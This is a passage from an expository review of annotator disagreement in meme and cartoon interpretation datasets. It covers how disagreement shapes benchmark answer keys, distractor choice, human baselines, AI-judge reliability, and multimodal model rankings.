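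Some projects mix the two approaches. In *Distinguishing Right from Wrong in Debates* (2026), a study of harmful Chinese memes, annotators first completed three trial rounds of 100 memes each, with group discussions meant to reduce "subjective bias". They then labelled both positive and negative interpretations, which leaves room for more than one reading. The discussions make sense if the bias is a tendency to argue one side badly, but less so if they lead the group to settle on one positive and one negative reading and drop the rest.

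### Splitting a label into its parts

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a way of separating these causes, which they adapt from research on surveys. Someone who usually watches three hours of television a day may report two hours in one survey and four in the next. Their true answer hasn't changed, so the difference is error. Another person may truly watch none. Survey researchers have long separated these two kinds of variation, and Chew and colleagues do the same for labels. In simplified form:

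Label = shared reading + the annotator's stable difference + error

The shared reading is how the population interprets the item. The stable difference is how far one annotator's interpretation consistently differs from the shared reading. Error is anything that stops annotators from recording what they think, such as tiredness or a slip of the mouse. The full framework also accounts separately for the item's difficulty and annotators' general habits, such as strictness.

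Suppose annotators rate the two-children cartoon from 1 (pure encouragement) to 7 (pure protest), and the population's average reading is 3. Ana and Ben both rate it 6, three points above the average, and their labels alone don't show why. The builder then asks them to rate it three more times, a month apart, without showing them their earlier answers.

| | First rating | Later ratings | Average | Stable difference | Error in the first rating |
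| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 6 | 4, 5, 5 | 5 | +2 | +1 |
| Ben | 6 | 2, 1, 3 | 3 | 0 | +3 |

Ana really does see more protest in the drawing than most people. Ben reads it as most people do, and his 6 was a slip. (Four ratings give only a rough average, so the true figures could differ somewhat.)

Asking more people once each wouldn't have separated these causes. Suppose one crowd holds two readings, with 60% always answering "encouragement" and 40% always answering "protest". In a second crowd, everyone is undecided and guesses "encouragement" with a probability of 60% and "protest" otherwise. If each person answers once, both crowds split 60 to 40, and two random people agree 52% of the time in either. If the same people answer again, everyone in the first crowd repeats their answer, but only 52% of the second crowd do.

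A repeated answer may still be a mistake. Someone who has never answered a school register may take "Here" as a remark about location every time. Annotators may also remember a striking cartoon and repeat their old answer to seem consistent. Dataset builders should therefore collect annotators' reasons as well as their repeated labels, and leave a long gap between rounds.

Chew and colleagues tested the framework on a dataset of sentence pairs rather than images. For this dataset, four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from the other in each of 500 pairs, and explained each answer. Two months later, they judged whether all the explanations, including their own, made sense, without knowing who had written them.

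On ambiguous items, where annotators accepted more than one answer as valid, the odds that a label differed from the consensus were nine times higher than on other items. This result is partly circular, because the consensus and the measure of ambiguity both came from the same judgements. But the odds that annotators rejected their own earlier explanations were about a third lower on ambiguous items, which is hard to explain if most of the disagreement was due to carelessness.

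Chew and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the dataset fits individual truths better than a single shared one. When they analysed whether one annotator accepted another's explanation, about half of the variation they could attribute came from how strict the judge was, about 40% from the item, and only about 10% from particular pairs of people who tended to accept or reject each other's reasoning. This pair effect is the clearest sign of shared readings. Strictness is also a stable difference between annotators, but someone who rejects many explanations doesn't necessarily read the sentences differently.

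They also warn that stable patterns don't prove that several readings are valid. Two people may agree because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same training examples, and a group that consistently disagrees with another may just know less about the subject.

### One annotator out of step

Leto, Das and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which the disagreement was mostly error in *Discovering Conceptual Metaphors Across Topics and Media Types*. Their system finds metaphors in political texts, such as a tweet about migrants "flooding" a country, and uses an AI model to interpret what each metaphor implies. Two annotators scored 100 of these interpretations on each of three topics by answering five yes-or-no questions about each interpretation, such as whether the implications were plausible and whether the model had identified the right target group.

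Agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1, was 0.873 for texts on abortion and 0.834 for gun control, but only 0.612 for immigration. Leto and colleagues attribute the low figure largely to one annotator applying the scoring rules differently from the other, which the two discovered when they went through their disagreements. Someone who saw only the figures might have concluded instead that immigration metaphors are more open to interpretation.

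It probably isn't the whole explanation, because the immigration interpretations also scored lowest for quality after the discussion. The model had often labelled anything hostile to immigration "Anti-Immigration Stance" instead of naming what the metaphor described. Such labels may be harder to judge than correct ones.

With only two annotators, the figures couldn't show which one was misapplying the rules, and it took a discussion to find out. A third annotator would have made this easier to spot but not certain, since the one who differs from the other two may be the only one following the rules. The high agreement on the other topics also helped, because it suggested that the rules were workable. A cartoon project could similarly check whether disagreement is concentrated in one annotator's work or spread across everyone who labelled a certain kind of drawing.

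### Groups that read the same meme differently

Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) show the opposite case in *Multi3Hate*. They translated the English captions of 300 memes into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and asked people in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China whether each meme was hate speech. At least five native speakers in each country judged every meme, and the majority decided that country's label.

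One meme has the caption "just in time for new year in cologne". Only the German annotators considered it hate speech. New Year's Eve 2015 in Cologne led to about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and a bitter argument about refugees. A viewer who doesn't know this sees a harmless joke about a party. The annotators from the other four countries were therefore wrong if the label should record what an informed viewer would understand, but right if it should record how people in their own country take the meme.

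On average, two countries gave the same label to 74% of the memes. The United States and India agreed on only 67%, and all five countries agreed on 44%. To check whether this was ordinary variation, Bui and colleagues repeatedly formed pairs of groups from annotators of all nationalities. These groups agreed 79% of the time on average, and the five-point gap between them and the pairs of countries was larger than chance would normally produce.

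The effect of nationality is probably larger than this comparison suggests. The random groups were themselves mixtures of nationalities, so cultural differences made their majorities less predictable. Two groups from the same country would have been a better comparison and would probably have agreed more than 79% of the time. However, people from different countries don't always read images differently. Three of the ten pairs of countries, each including Germany, didn't agree significantly less than the random groups.

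No annotator in this study labelled the same meme twice. Repeat labelling matters less for groups than for individuals, because one person's slips tend to cancel out over several annotators and 300 memes, while differences shared by the group don't. Bui and colleagues also recruited seven people with ties to both the United States and India to explain why the two countries' labels differed. About 85% of the reasons they gave concerned culture, such as social norms or stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries. About 5% were language errors, and 10% were ambiguous cases that may reflect noise or personal taste. The 85% is probably somewhat too high, since people chosen for knowing two cultures will tend to look for cultural reasons.

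Groups can differ for reasons other than nationality, and the differences may appear only for certain images. *Exploratory study on the role of emotion regulation in perceived valence, humour* compared people with and without symptoms of depression. Those with symptoms gave memes about depression an average humour rating of 3.81, compared with 2.78 from those without. The groups didn't differ on neutral memes, so the gap wasn't due to one group giving higher ratings in general. A dataset builder who recruited only people without symptoms would conclude that memes about depression weren't very funny and have no reason to suspect that another group disagreed.

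### What a dataset loses with its contested images

Many dataset builders avoid having to tell mistakes from different readings by removing items on which qualified people disagreed. Yang and colleagues say that DEEPEVAL keeps only images with an agreed meaning. Its scores are therefore meant to describe how well models interpret clear cartoons, which is a narrower ability than interpreting cartoons in general.

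DEEPEVAL doesn't report how many cartoons it dropped, but other datasets show that the number can be large. For *IRON-Meme* (2026), three students, all aged 24, labelled which social groups appear in a meme and what role each plays in its story. They reached a consensus on 1,112 memes, about 79% of the total, and the other 298 or so were dropped. All three agreed on only 31% of the total, so about six in ten of the memes with a consensus had only majority agreement. For NORMVIZ, Yerukola and colleagues kept about 39% of 8,456 pairs of images, but disagreement accounts for only some of the loss because they also removed pairs for other reasons, such as images that didn't show the intended behaviour.

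Removing items that annotators disagree on can also change what a dataset is about. If Bui and colleagues had kept only the memes that all five countries labelled the same way, 132 of the 300 would have remained. Countries agreed on 78% of the memes about religion but only 61% of those about transgender people, where the United States and China agreed on just 42%. The smaller dataset would almost certainly have contained a lower share of memes about transgender people. Someone who used it to test a model would learn little about how the model handles a subject on which people particularly disagree.

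The annotators' background determines which images count as contested. A German team would probably find the Cologne meme clear and keep it, and an American team would probably do the same but give it the opposite label. Only a mixed team would notice a problem. A builder who removes the images that similar annotators disagree on therefore keeps many that are contested more widely, each with a single label.

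DEEPEVAL probably also contains contested images, since its two-inspector rule would keep about 94% of cartoons with a 60-to-40 split under the assumptions used earlier. If so, its scores describe mostly clear cases and an unknown number of contested ones where the first accepted reading became the answer.

A good argument for removal is that a test needs an answer key its makers can defend. If one model answers "protest" for the two children and another gets the mark for answering "encouragement", the difference in their scores doesn't show which one interprets cartoons better. Enough questions like that could rank the models in the wrong order. Clear cartoons are also a reasonable place to start, since a model that can't interpret them is unlikely to do well on harder ones.

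This defence justifies leaving contested images out of the main score, but not discarding them or presenting the score as a measure of understanding images in general. Builders could publish the removed images in a separate file with all the labels people gave them, at almost no cost because they have already paid for the labels. Other researchers could then see which subjects had been removed.

### Alternatives to a single key

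Builders who want to keep contested images in the test have at least four options. The costs below are rough estimates for 1,001 cartoons, based on $2 for a newly written meaning, as before, and 20 cents for one person to choose a reading from a list (one minute at $12 an hour).

| Remedy | Entry for the two-children cartoon | Rough extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several accepted answers | "Encouragement" or "protest" | $2,000 for a second meaning per cartoon |
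| A distribution over readings | 60% encouragement, 40% protest | $18,000 for 92 viewers per cartoon |
| Separate keys by group | Country A: encouragement; country B: protest | $5,000 for five viewers in each of five countries |
| A key that states whose reading it records | "Encouragement, according to graduates recruited online" | Almost nothing |

Accepting several answers is the simplest change to the key. *MemeCULT-1K* (2026), a dataset of South Asian memes, keeps explanations from three annotators for each meme, though these aren't necessarily different readings. In its sample entry, about two Bangladeshi cricketers, two explanations say that both men broke the stumps before catching the ball, and the third says that the meme exaggerates their blunders for comic effect. The project measures consistency by how similar the three explanations are in meaning, so a meme with two real readings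 would look less consistent than a meme with one.

Three wordings of the same reading are still useful, because a model's answer can match any of them. If the explanations contain different readings, somebody has to decide which are good enough to accept, and accepting more of them makes guessing easier. On a question with four options, accepting two instead of one raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50%. A reading that 5% of viewers share also gets the same credit as one that 60% share.

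A distribution keeps that information. The model gives a probability for each reading, and the scorer compares these with the shares of people who chose them. A common measure is cross-entropy, for which lower is better:

Cross-entropy = −(0.6 × ln p + 0.4 × ln q)

Here p and q are the model's probabilities for encouragement and protest, and ln is the natural logarithm. A model that assigns them 60% and 40% scores 0.67, the best possible result for this cartoon. One that assigns 90% and 10% scores 0.98, although both models give the more popular reading the higher probability.

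The main problem with using a distribution of readings is that it takes many viewers. If 60% of people favour one reading, it takes about 92 viewers to estimate that share to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence. With five viewers, the less popular reading would come out ahead about 32% of the time. A distribution also counts careless answers as readings. If one viewer in ten clicks at random, the model loses marks for not predicting those clicks.

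Separate keys for each group are useful when there is evidence of stable differences between the groups. Bui and colleagues used them to find that models matched the American labels best in 42 of 50 combinations of model, language and type of input, which a single merged key would have hidden. But each group's key can still hide disagreement within the group, as the original key did. Krippendorff's alpha within each country was only 0.39 to 0.47, so the "Indian" label for a meme was often the view of a narrow majority. Somebody also has to choose the groups, and a key for each country would not help if readings of the two-children cartoon depended mainly on whether a viewer had ever shared a phone with three siblings.

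The last option is to keep one answer but specify which group it represents. NORMVIZ does this in the question itself, where models must judge a behaviour "in the context of" a named country's norms. A model can then give the right answer even if it would judge the behaviour acceptable elsewhere. But members of the named group may still disagree, and the majority view of three annotators can end up presented as the view of a whole country.

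It also changes the skill the benchmark tests, from interpreting an image to predicting how certain people will interpret it. People can do this to some extent. Organisciak asked crowd workers to work out what a particular person would like and answer for that person, and found that this worked especially well for tasks with a wide range of possible answers. It would probably work less well for a whole group, because annotators who don't belong to the group may fall back on stereotypes.

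For a dataset like DEEPEVAL, combining methods would be cheaper than collecting a distribution of readings for every cartoon. The builders could state whose reading the answer key records, pay about $2,000 for a second, independently written meaning for each cartoon, and recruit 92 viewers only for cartoons where the two meanings differ. If 300 cartoons had differing meanings, the viewers would cost about $5,500. Asking 20 of the viewers to answer again a month later would cost another $1,200 and show whether they held two stable readings or were guessing.

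## From annotations to benchmark scores

Most benchmarks keep a single answer for each question. To score a model against a written meaning, builders either turn the meaning into a multiple-choice question or compare it with text the model writes. The choice of method can change which models score well, even when the meanings stay the same.

### Where the wrong options come from

Each DEEPEVAL question offers the annotated answer and three distractors, so Yang and colleagues needed about 3,000 distractors for the meanings alone. They thought it would be too expensive to have people write them all, so they reused the meanings of other cartoons. CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, ranked those meanings by their similarity to the cartoon in the question. ChatGPT removed the ones that were too close to the correct answer, and the three highest-ranked of the rest became the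 distractors.

With this method, annotators wrote all four options under the same rules, so the right one shouldn't stand out by its style. In II-Bench and CII-Bench, annotators wrote five wrong options for each right answer and may have taken less care over them. Zhang and colleagues gave the CII-Bench questions to three language models without the images. Guessing would score about 17%, and the models scored 22%, 27% and 32.5%. Someone who knew 19% of the answers and guessed the rest would match the best score. Most questions do need the image, as Zhang and colleagues conclude, but the text of a fair number seems to hint at the answer.

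DEEPEVAL's method can make a disputed answer key look certain. Suppose the distractors for the two-children cartoon come from cartoons about exam stress, phone addiction and child labour. A model will choose "Rich or poor, every child has the right to learn" whether it sees protest or encouragement in the drawing, because no other option fits nearly as well. Nearly everyone who takes the test will choose it too, since the question doesn't test the point on which people differ.

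This seems to happen with DEEPEVAL's titles. Many titles might suit the same cartoon, yet the people Yang and colleagues tested picked the annotated one 94% of the time. The builders had removed confusing alternatives by hand, so the result shows that the annotated title was usually the best of the four options, not that it was the only good title.

The method can also leave a question with two correct answers, because searching a thousand texts for the ones that best fit a picture can easily turn up a second correct reading. If another cartoon in the dataset protests against unequal schooling, CLIP would probably rank its meaning near the top, because it fits the two children well. ChatGPT was asked to compare meanings with the annotated answer, and it might keep this one because a complaint about schools makes a different claim from advice to keep learning. Both answers would then be defensible,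 but only one would earn a mark. Yang and colleagues checked the finished questions themselves, and that was the last chance to catch such cases.

CLIP may also make the questions hard for the wrong reason. A program that always picked the option CLIP rated highest would be right only when CLIP rated the annotated meaning above the three best-fitting alternatives in the dataset. Three of the ten models that Yang and colleagues tested scored between 15.7% and 17.4%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. These models may have chosen the texts that shared the most with the picture, or they may often have failed to give a valid answer.

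The choice of distractors also affects which skill a question tests. According to Zhang and colleagues, CII-Bench's options typically include positive, neutral and negative ones, so a model that can identify the mood of an image can rule some of them out. When the models were given the mood, 12 of 18 scored higher, mostly by a point or two. For the two-children cartoon, the word "positive" would almost give away the answer "encouragement".

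### How well people do

People answered 100 randomly chosen DEEPEVAL questions of each type and scored 100% on descriptions, 94% on titles and 93% on meanings. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval for the meanings score is about 86% to 97%. GPT-4V's 63% is far below that range, but a model's score of 90% would not be clearly different from the human score. The interval accounts only for the random choice of questions. People with a different background from the annotators might have scored lower whichever questions were chosen.

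For II-Bench, Liu and colleagues report an average human score of 90.3% and a best score of 98.2%. The best score is more informative about the answer key. If the top scorer answered all 1,399 test questions, they disagreed with the key about 25 times, compared with about 136 times for an average participant. The top scorer therefore matched the key on most of the questions an average participant missed. Those misses could be lapses or misreadings, but the top scorer may also have thought more like the annotators.

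The human scores on CII-Bench are harder to explain. At least five people had checked each question, yet three Chinese PhD students averaged 78.2%, and the best of them, at 81.0%, disagreed with the answer key on nearly one question in five.

Missing knowledge is part of the reason. The students averaged 65.9% on traditional Chinese culture, where Zhang and colleagues note that questions often require deep cultural knowledge. Annotators could look up what a crane or a pine tree stands for, and the students would have been at a disadvantage if they had to answer from memory. But they also missed 19% of the questions about everyday life and 17% of those about society, which shouldn't require looking anything up. Judging by the number of images on each subject, culture and art together account for only about half of the students' misses.

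The rest could come from the difficulty of the questions, since each has six options and some are close, or from a doubtful answer key. If the five checkers saw the proposed answer, they may all have found it acceptable even if they were unlikely to choose it themselves.

The students' individual answers would help separate these causes. If a question is hard and three students pick among its five distractors at random, they will all pick the same one only 4% of the time. When all three choose the same "wrong" option, either it is a very tempting mistake or the key is wrong, and someone should recheck the question. Letting the students retake the test with reference books would show how much of the gap is due to knowledge.

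The CII-Bench team's analysis of model errors has no category for questions whose answer key is doubtful. Experts sorted 100 of GPT-4o's wrong answers into five categories by cause. The largest were overlooked information (36 answers) and "over-inference" (25), in which the model tended to pick a more exaggerated or abstract meaning than the annotated one. Many of the over-inference answers were surely mistakes, but a model that chose "unequal access to schooling" when the annotated answer was "keep learning" could easily end up in the same category.

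### What wrong keys do to scores

Suppose a share e of the keys is wrong, and each wrong key is a random pick from the other k − 1 options. A perfect model then scores 1 − e, because it loses every question with a wrong key. A weaker model gets a little back, since its own mistakes sometimes match the wrong key. If it is truly right on a share a of the questions and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other options, its expected score is:

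Score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e / (k − 1)

The first part covers questions where the model and the key are both right, and the second covers questions where both are wrong but happen to give the same answer. Raising a by one percentage point raises the score by (1 − e) − e/(k − 1) points, which simplifies to 1 − ek/(k − 1).

With six options and 10% of keys wrong, that factor is 1 − 0.12, or 0.88. Two models that are truly right on 80% and 70% of the questions would score 72.4% and 63.6%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.8.

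| Share of keys that are wrong | Score of a perfect model | A 10-point gap with four options | A 10-point gap with six options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 98% | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| 5% | 95% | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| 10% | 90% | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| 20% | 80% | 7.3 | 7.6 |

Random errors in the answer key are fairly harmless to a ranking. They lower good scores, leave a random guesser's score unchanged, and on average keep the models in the same order. But they also narrow the gaps between scores, making them harder to distinguish from chance. With 10% of keys wrong, a benchmark needs roughly 30% more questions to establish the order with the same confidence.

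The formula can also be used to estimate the maximum share of random errors in II-Bench's answer key. If 10% of the keyed answers were wrong, nobody could score much above 90%, but one person scored 98.2%, so the share is probably about 2% at most. The best human score on CII-Bench, 81.0%, would allow an error share of up to about 19%, although difficulty and missing knowledge must account for some of the lost points.

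Errors that follow a pattern are much worse. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's cartoons are labelled uplifting in the answer key when the right reading is protest. Model A reads all of these cartoons correctly and is right on 80% of the others. Model B labels all of them uplifting and is right on 75% of the others.

| | Truly right | Score against the faulty key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 82% | 72% |
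| Model B | 67.5% | 77.5% |

The worse model now leads by more than five points. Adding questions with the same fault would only make the wrong order look more certain. One annotator's taste, an example in the guidelines or a chatbot's tendencies could each produce such a pattern. A human baseline might not expose it, because people who share the annotators' outlook would choose the same uplifting answers and score well. For the same reason, the 98.2% scored by II-Bench's best participant doesn't rule out errors which that participant shared with the annotators.

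### Does the ranking change with the labels?

Researchers can find out how much a ranking depends on the labels by having someone label the same images again. Fecso, Morano and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Visual Grounding Benchmark for Retinal OCT with Multimodal Large Language Models*, using 815 eye scans on which ophthalmologists had drawn boxes around 13 kinds of abnormality. A second reading of 84 scans matched the first poorly, with an F1 of 41.0%. Agreement was 90% for holes in the centre of the retina, which are easy to see, and about 16% for thin membranes on its surface, where the two readings often differed on whether a membrane was present.

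Even so, the 28 models ranked in nearly the same order on both sets of labels. The rank correlation was 0.956, where 1 means an identical order, and the same model came first both times. Scores averaged 2.2 percentage points lower with the second set.

This is good evidence that a ranking can stay the same despite a lot of disagreement, but the conditions made that more likely. The models' scores on the full benchmark ranged from 1.6% to 33.9%, and gaps that wide are hard to reverse. Some of the disagreement was also about how to draw boxes around blurred or scattered patches, which probably affects most models in a similar way. On a cartoon benchmark, the leading models may be only a few points apart, and two groups of annotators may differ in a consistent direction, for example towards encouragement or protest, so a cartoon project would need to run its own test. New meanings for 84 cartoons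 would cost about $170 at the earlier estimate of $2 each, plus the work of turning them into questions.

Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, examined whether models that do well on agreed labels also do well on contested ones, using people's answers to five questions about 300 TikTok posts related to a German state election. People agreed well on whether a post was political and whether it concerned the state of Saxony, with Krippendorff's alphas of 0.81 and 0.74. They agreed less on whether it was intolerant, amusing or thought-provoking, with alphas from 0.38 to 0.55.

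The study tested three sizes of model from each of two families, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL. On the agreed questions, the largest Qwen model did best, while the largest and medium-sized Gemma models were about equal. On the contested questions, the medium-sized Gemma model matched or beat the largest in five of six comparisons, but the largest Qwen model still led in four of six. The results therefore only partly support Ruiz and colleagues' conclusion that larger models excel where people agree and medium-sized ones often do better where they don't.

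The two groups also differ in more than their level of disagreement. Ruiz and colleagues divided their data by question rather than by post, so a post that everyone called intolerant still counted as contested. They scored models on agreed questions by whether they matched the majority, and on contested questions by how closely their answers over five runs matched the split among the annotators. If three of five people call a post intolerant, a model that labels it intolerant in all five runs has a squared error of 0.16, and one that does so in three runs has none. Both would be correct if scored against the majority label. Large models may have done worse partly because they gave the same answer every time.

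It would be better to sort the cartoons by how much people disagreed about each one and use the same measure throughout. Until someone does this, a ranking based on DEEPEVAL's mostly clear cartoons is weak evidence of which model best handles contested ones.

### Free-text answers and AI judges

A model that writes its own interpretation has no answer options to guide it. Benchmark builders often use another AI model, called the judge, to decide whether the interpretation matches the annotated meaning.

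The older alternative is to calculate how similar the two texts are. In *Semantic Similarity is a Spurious Measure of Comic Understanding* (2026), interpretations of comics by four of the models tested had average similarities between 0.836 and 0.855 to the reference interpretations. As with BERTScore, differences that small are weak evidence of which models understood the comics.

A judge can do better because it can compare claims, but reports of its accuracy are often hard to interpret. Zhang and Niu (2025), in *Let Androids Dream*, had GPT-4o mark interpretations from 1 to 5, and its marks were within one point of the average human mark for 95.7% of answers. This standard is generous, because a judge that gave every answer a 3 would be within one point of any human mark from 2 to 4. For CII-Bench's traditional paintings, Zhang and colleagues report 98% consistency between GPT-4o's marks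 and those of three PhD students, but GPT-4o was marking its own descriptions.

*Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) reports lower agreement on a benchmark that asks models to produce images, video and other media. A judge with written criteria agreed with people on 70.8% of judgements, and Scott's pi, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, was 0.41. The people scored the output without seeing the criteria, so some of the disagreement may be about which qualities mattered.

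*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) examined a judge more closely, though that judge marked pictures rather than interpretations. Four people rated 168 AI-generated pictures from 0 to 2 on how well they showed the intended subject. The raters' Fleiss' kappa was 0.35, and the judge's weighted kappa against their majority rating was 0.73.

The judge was about as reliable as one more person. When Xu and colleagues used weighted kappa for everyone, pairs of people averaged 0.53, and the judge's agreement with individual people averaged 0.56. The judge seems twice as reliable as a person only when its weighted kappa is compared with people's Fleiss' kappa, because weighted kappa gives credit for near misses and Fleiss' kappa does not.

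The rest of the difference comes from the majority vote. Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) explain why in *NegT2IBench*, a test of whether image generators obey instructions such as "a non-wooden bench". They scored each of three annotators against the majority of the other two, but scored automatic evaluators against the majority of all three. The majority of three is less noisy, so an evaluator can score higher than the human figure without being better than a human.

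For example, suppose three people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them agree on 68% of questions. Their majority answer is right about 90% of the time, and a fourth, equally accurate person would agree with it on 74% of questions. The fourth person looks six points better than the other three only because they are compared with the majority, while the other three are compared with each other.

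Good overall agreement can also hide a bias towards one kind of answer. In a further test on 40 subjects, Xu and colleagues compared pictures made from a short, correct description with ones made from the generator's own longer plan. The judge rated the first kind 0.38 points higher on the scale from 0 to 2, whereas two people put the difference at 0.03. The 168 pictures had shown no such bias, but they were too few to detect one below about 0.45 points. Xu and colleagues dropped the claim that short descriptions were better. To check whether a judge favours one model over another, builders need people to mark both models' answers to the same questions.

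The wording of the judge's question also matters. When Elfatairy and colleagues asked judges whether a bench was "non-wooden" instead of whether it was wooden, agreement with people fell for all eight judges, with drops in kappa from 0.013 to 0.188. A judge might similarly mark an interpretation of a cartoon differently when asked whether it misses the point than when asked whether it captures the point.

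Judges may also favour long answers when they score interpretations of images. In *MetaphorStar*, Zhang, Niu and Li (2026) trained the same small model in several ways. One version first imitated worked examples, then learned from rewards for correct answers. It scored 3.66 out of 5 for free text but only 28% on multiple-choice questions. A version that learned only from rewards scored 3.22 and 74%. The researchers attribute this to the judge mistaking long answers, which often contained contradictory viewpoints, for thorough ones.

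Zhang, Niu and Li have a stake in this explanation, because the method they recommend did worse with the judge. Imitation may also have harmed multiple-choice answers in particular. Still, the bias is plausible, and it would be a particular problem for cartoons whose meaning is contested. If an answer finds both encouragement and protest in the two children, a judge with only one reference meaning has little basis for deciding whether that answer is padded or the best available.

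M3R-Bench limits how much fluent writing can raise a model's score. Its judge marks an explanation only if the model's short answer is right, and otherwise the explanation gets zero. The drawback is that a model can lose marks twice over one disputed short answer. If the attitude of the two-children cartoon is positive in the answer key, a model that answers "negative" also gets zero for its explanation, however good its reasons are.

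### Model scores in 2024 and 2026

In 2024, people were far ahead of models on all three multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-4V scored 63% on DEEPEVAL's questions about meaning, and the best open model, CogVLM, scored 32%. The best model in the original II-Bench results, Qwen-VL-MAX, scored 74.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet later reached 80.9%. The best model on CII-Bench, Qwen2-VL-72B, scored 64.4%.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. DEEPEVAL seems to have no published results for current models, so its 30-point gap is between people and a model from 2023. Newer results for II-Bench and CII-Bench come from S100, a set of 100 questions that Zhang and Niu selected by hand from both. They have since added results for models from 2026.

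| Model | English, multiple choice | Chinese, multiple choice | English, free text (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 80% | 3.06 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 84% | 82% | 3.80 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78% | 84% | 3.46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78% | 58% | 3.12 |
| Grok 4.6 | 76% | 84% | 3.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 54% | 3.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58% | 54% | 2.86 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's 88% in English is close to the human average of 90.3% on the full II-Bench. In Chinese, four of the seven models scored higher than the three students' average of 78.2% on the full CII-Bench. The models answered only a subset of the questions, but this subset doesn't seem much easier or harder than the full benchmarks. GPT-4o originally scored 74% on the subset's English questions and 58% on its Chinese ones, compared with 72.6% on the full II-Bench and 54.1% on the full CII-Bench.

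All the multiple-choice scores are even numbers, which suggests 50 questions in each language. If so, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro's English score runs from about 76% to 94%. The table can't show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than Qwen3.8-max, or whether either model is better or worse than an average person. The ranking also depends on the question format, since Gemini 3.1 Pro comes first for multiple choice in English and fifth for free text.

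Some of the scores are probably too low. Zhang and Niu tested these seven models through a third-party service. When they retested GPT-4o through it, its English score was 52% instead of 74%. That 22-point difference for one model is larger than most of the gaps in the table, so the low Claude scores in particular shouldn't count as evidence that those models interpret images badly. Stronger models have also come out since.

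### What it means to score above people

A model that scores above the human baseline has matched the answer key more often than the people who took the test, sometimes because it knows more. On the Chinese questions in *MANBench* (2025), a general test of multimodal models, people averaged 37% for knowledge and the best person scored 75%. InternVL2.5-78B, an open model, scored 83%, although it was slightly worse than the average person at puzzles. Knowing what a crane stands for is part of interpreting a Chinese painting, so a model deserves credit for this kind of advantage.

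A model can also outscore people by predicting the majority's answer. Suppose 20% of the cartoons in a test are contested, 60% of people prefer one reading of each, and the answer key always gives that reading. People who answer the clear cartoons perfectly and choose their own reading of the others will average 92%. A model that always picks the more popular reading will score 100%. The model would be better than any one person at guessing what most people think, but it might be no better at interpreting cartoons. Something similar may have happened in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) if its key combined several people's judgements. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 84% at assessing AI-generated images, and the best person scored about 73%.

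Training on a benchmark's annotations gives a model another advantage. Zhang, Niu and Li had GPT-4.1 turn II-Bench's images and explanations into 14,099 true-or-false questions, and trained their models on some of them. One model's score on the English S100 questions rose from 46% to 74%. The models probably learned more than answers, because the researchers kept the images in their true-or-false test out of the training data, and the models also improved on some unrelated reasoning tests. But a model trained on these annotators' explanations also learns what kind of message they tend to find, and the people it is compared with had no such practice.

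Some scores are too high to reflect understanding alone. If 10% of the answers in the answer key are wrong at random, someone who interprets every image correctly will score about 90%. A model that scores 97% on a large test has almost certainly learned some of the wrong answers too, perhaps from a copy of the key in its training data.

The most useful questions to examine are the ones the model got right and most people got wrong. A builder could show new participants both answers, without saying which is the key, and ask them to choose. The participants would then read the reasons for each answer and choose again. If they switch to the model's answer after learning what the crane means, that answer reflected knowledge they had lacked. If they understand the reasons and still prefer the other answer, the key is probably wrong.
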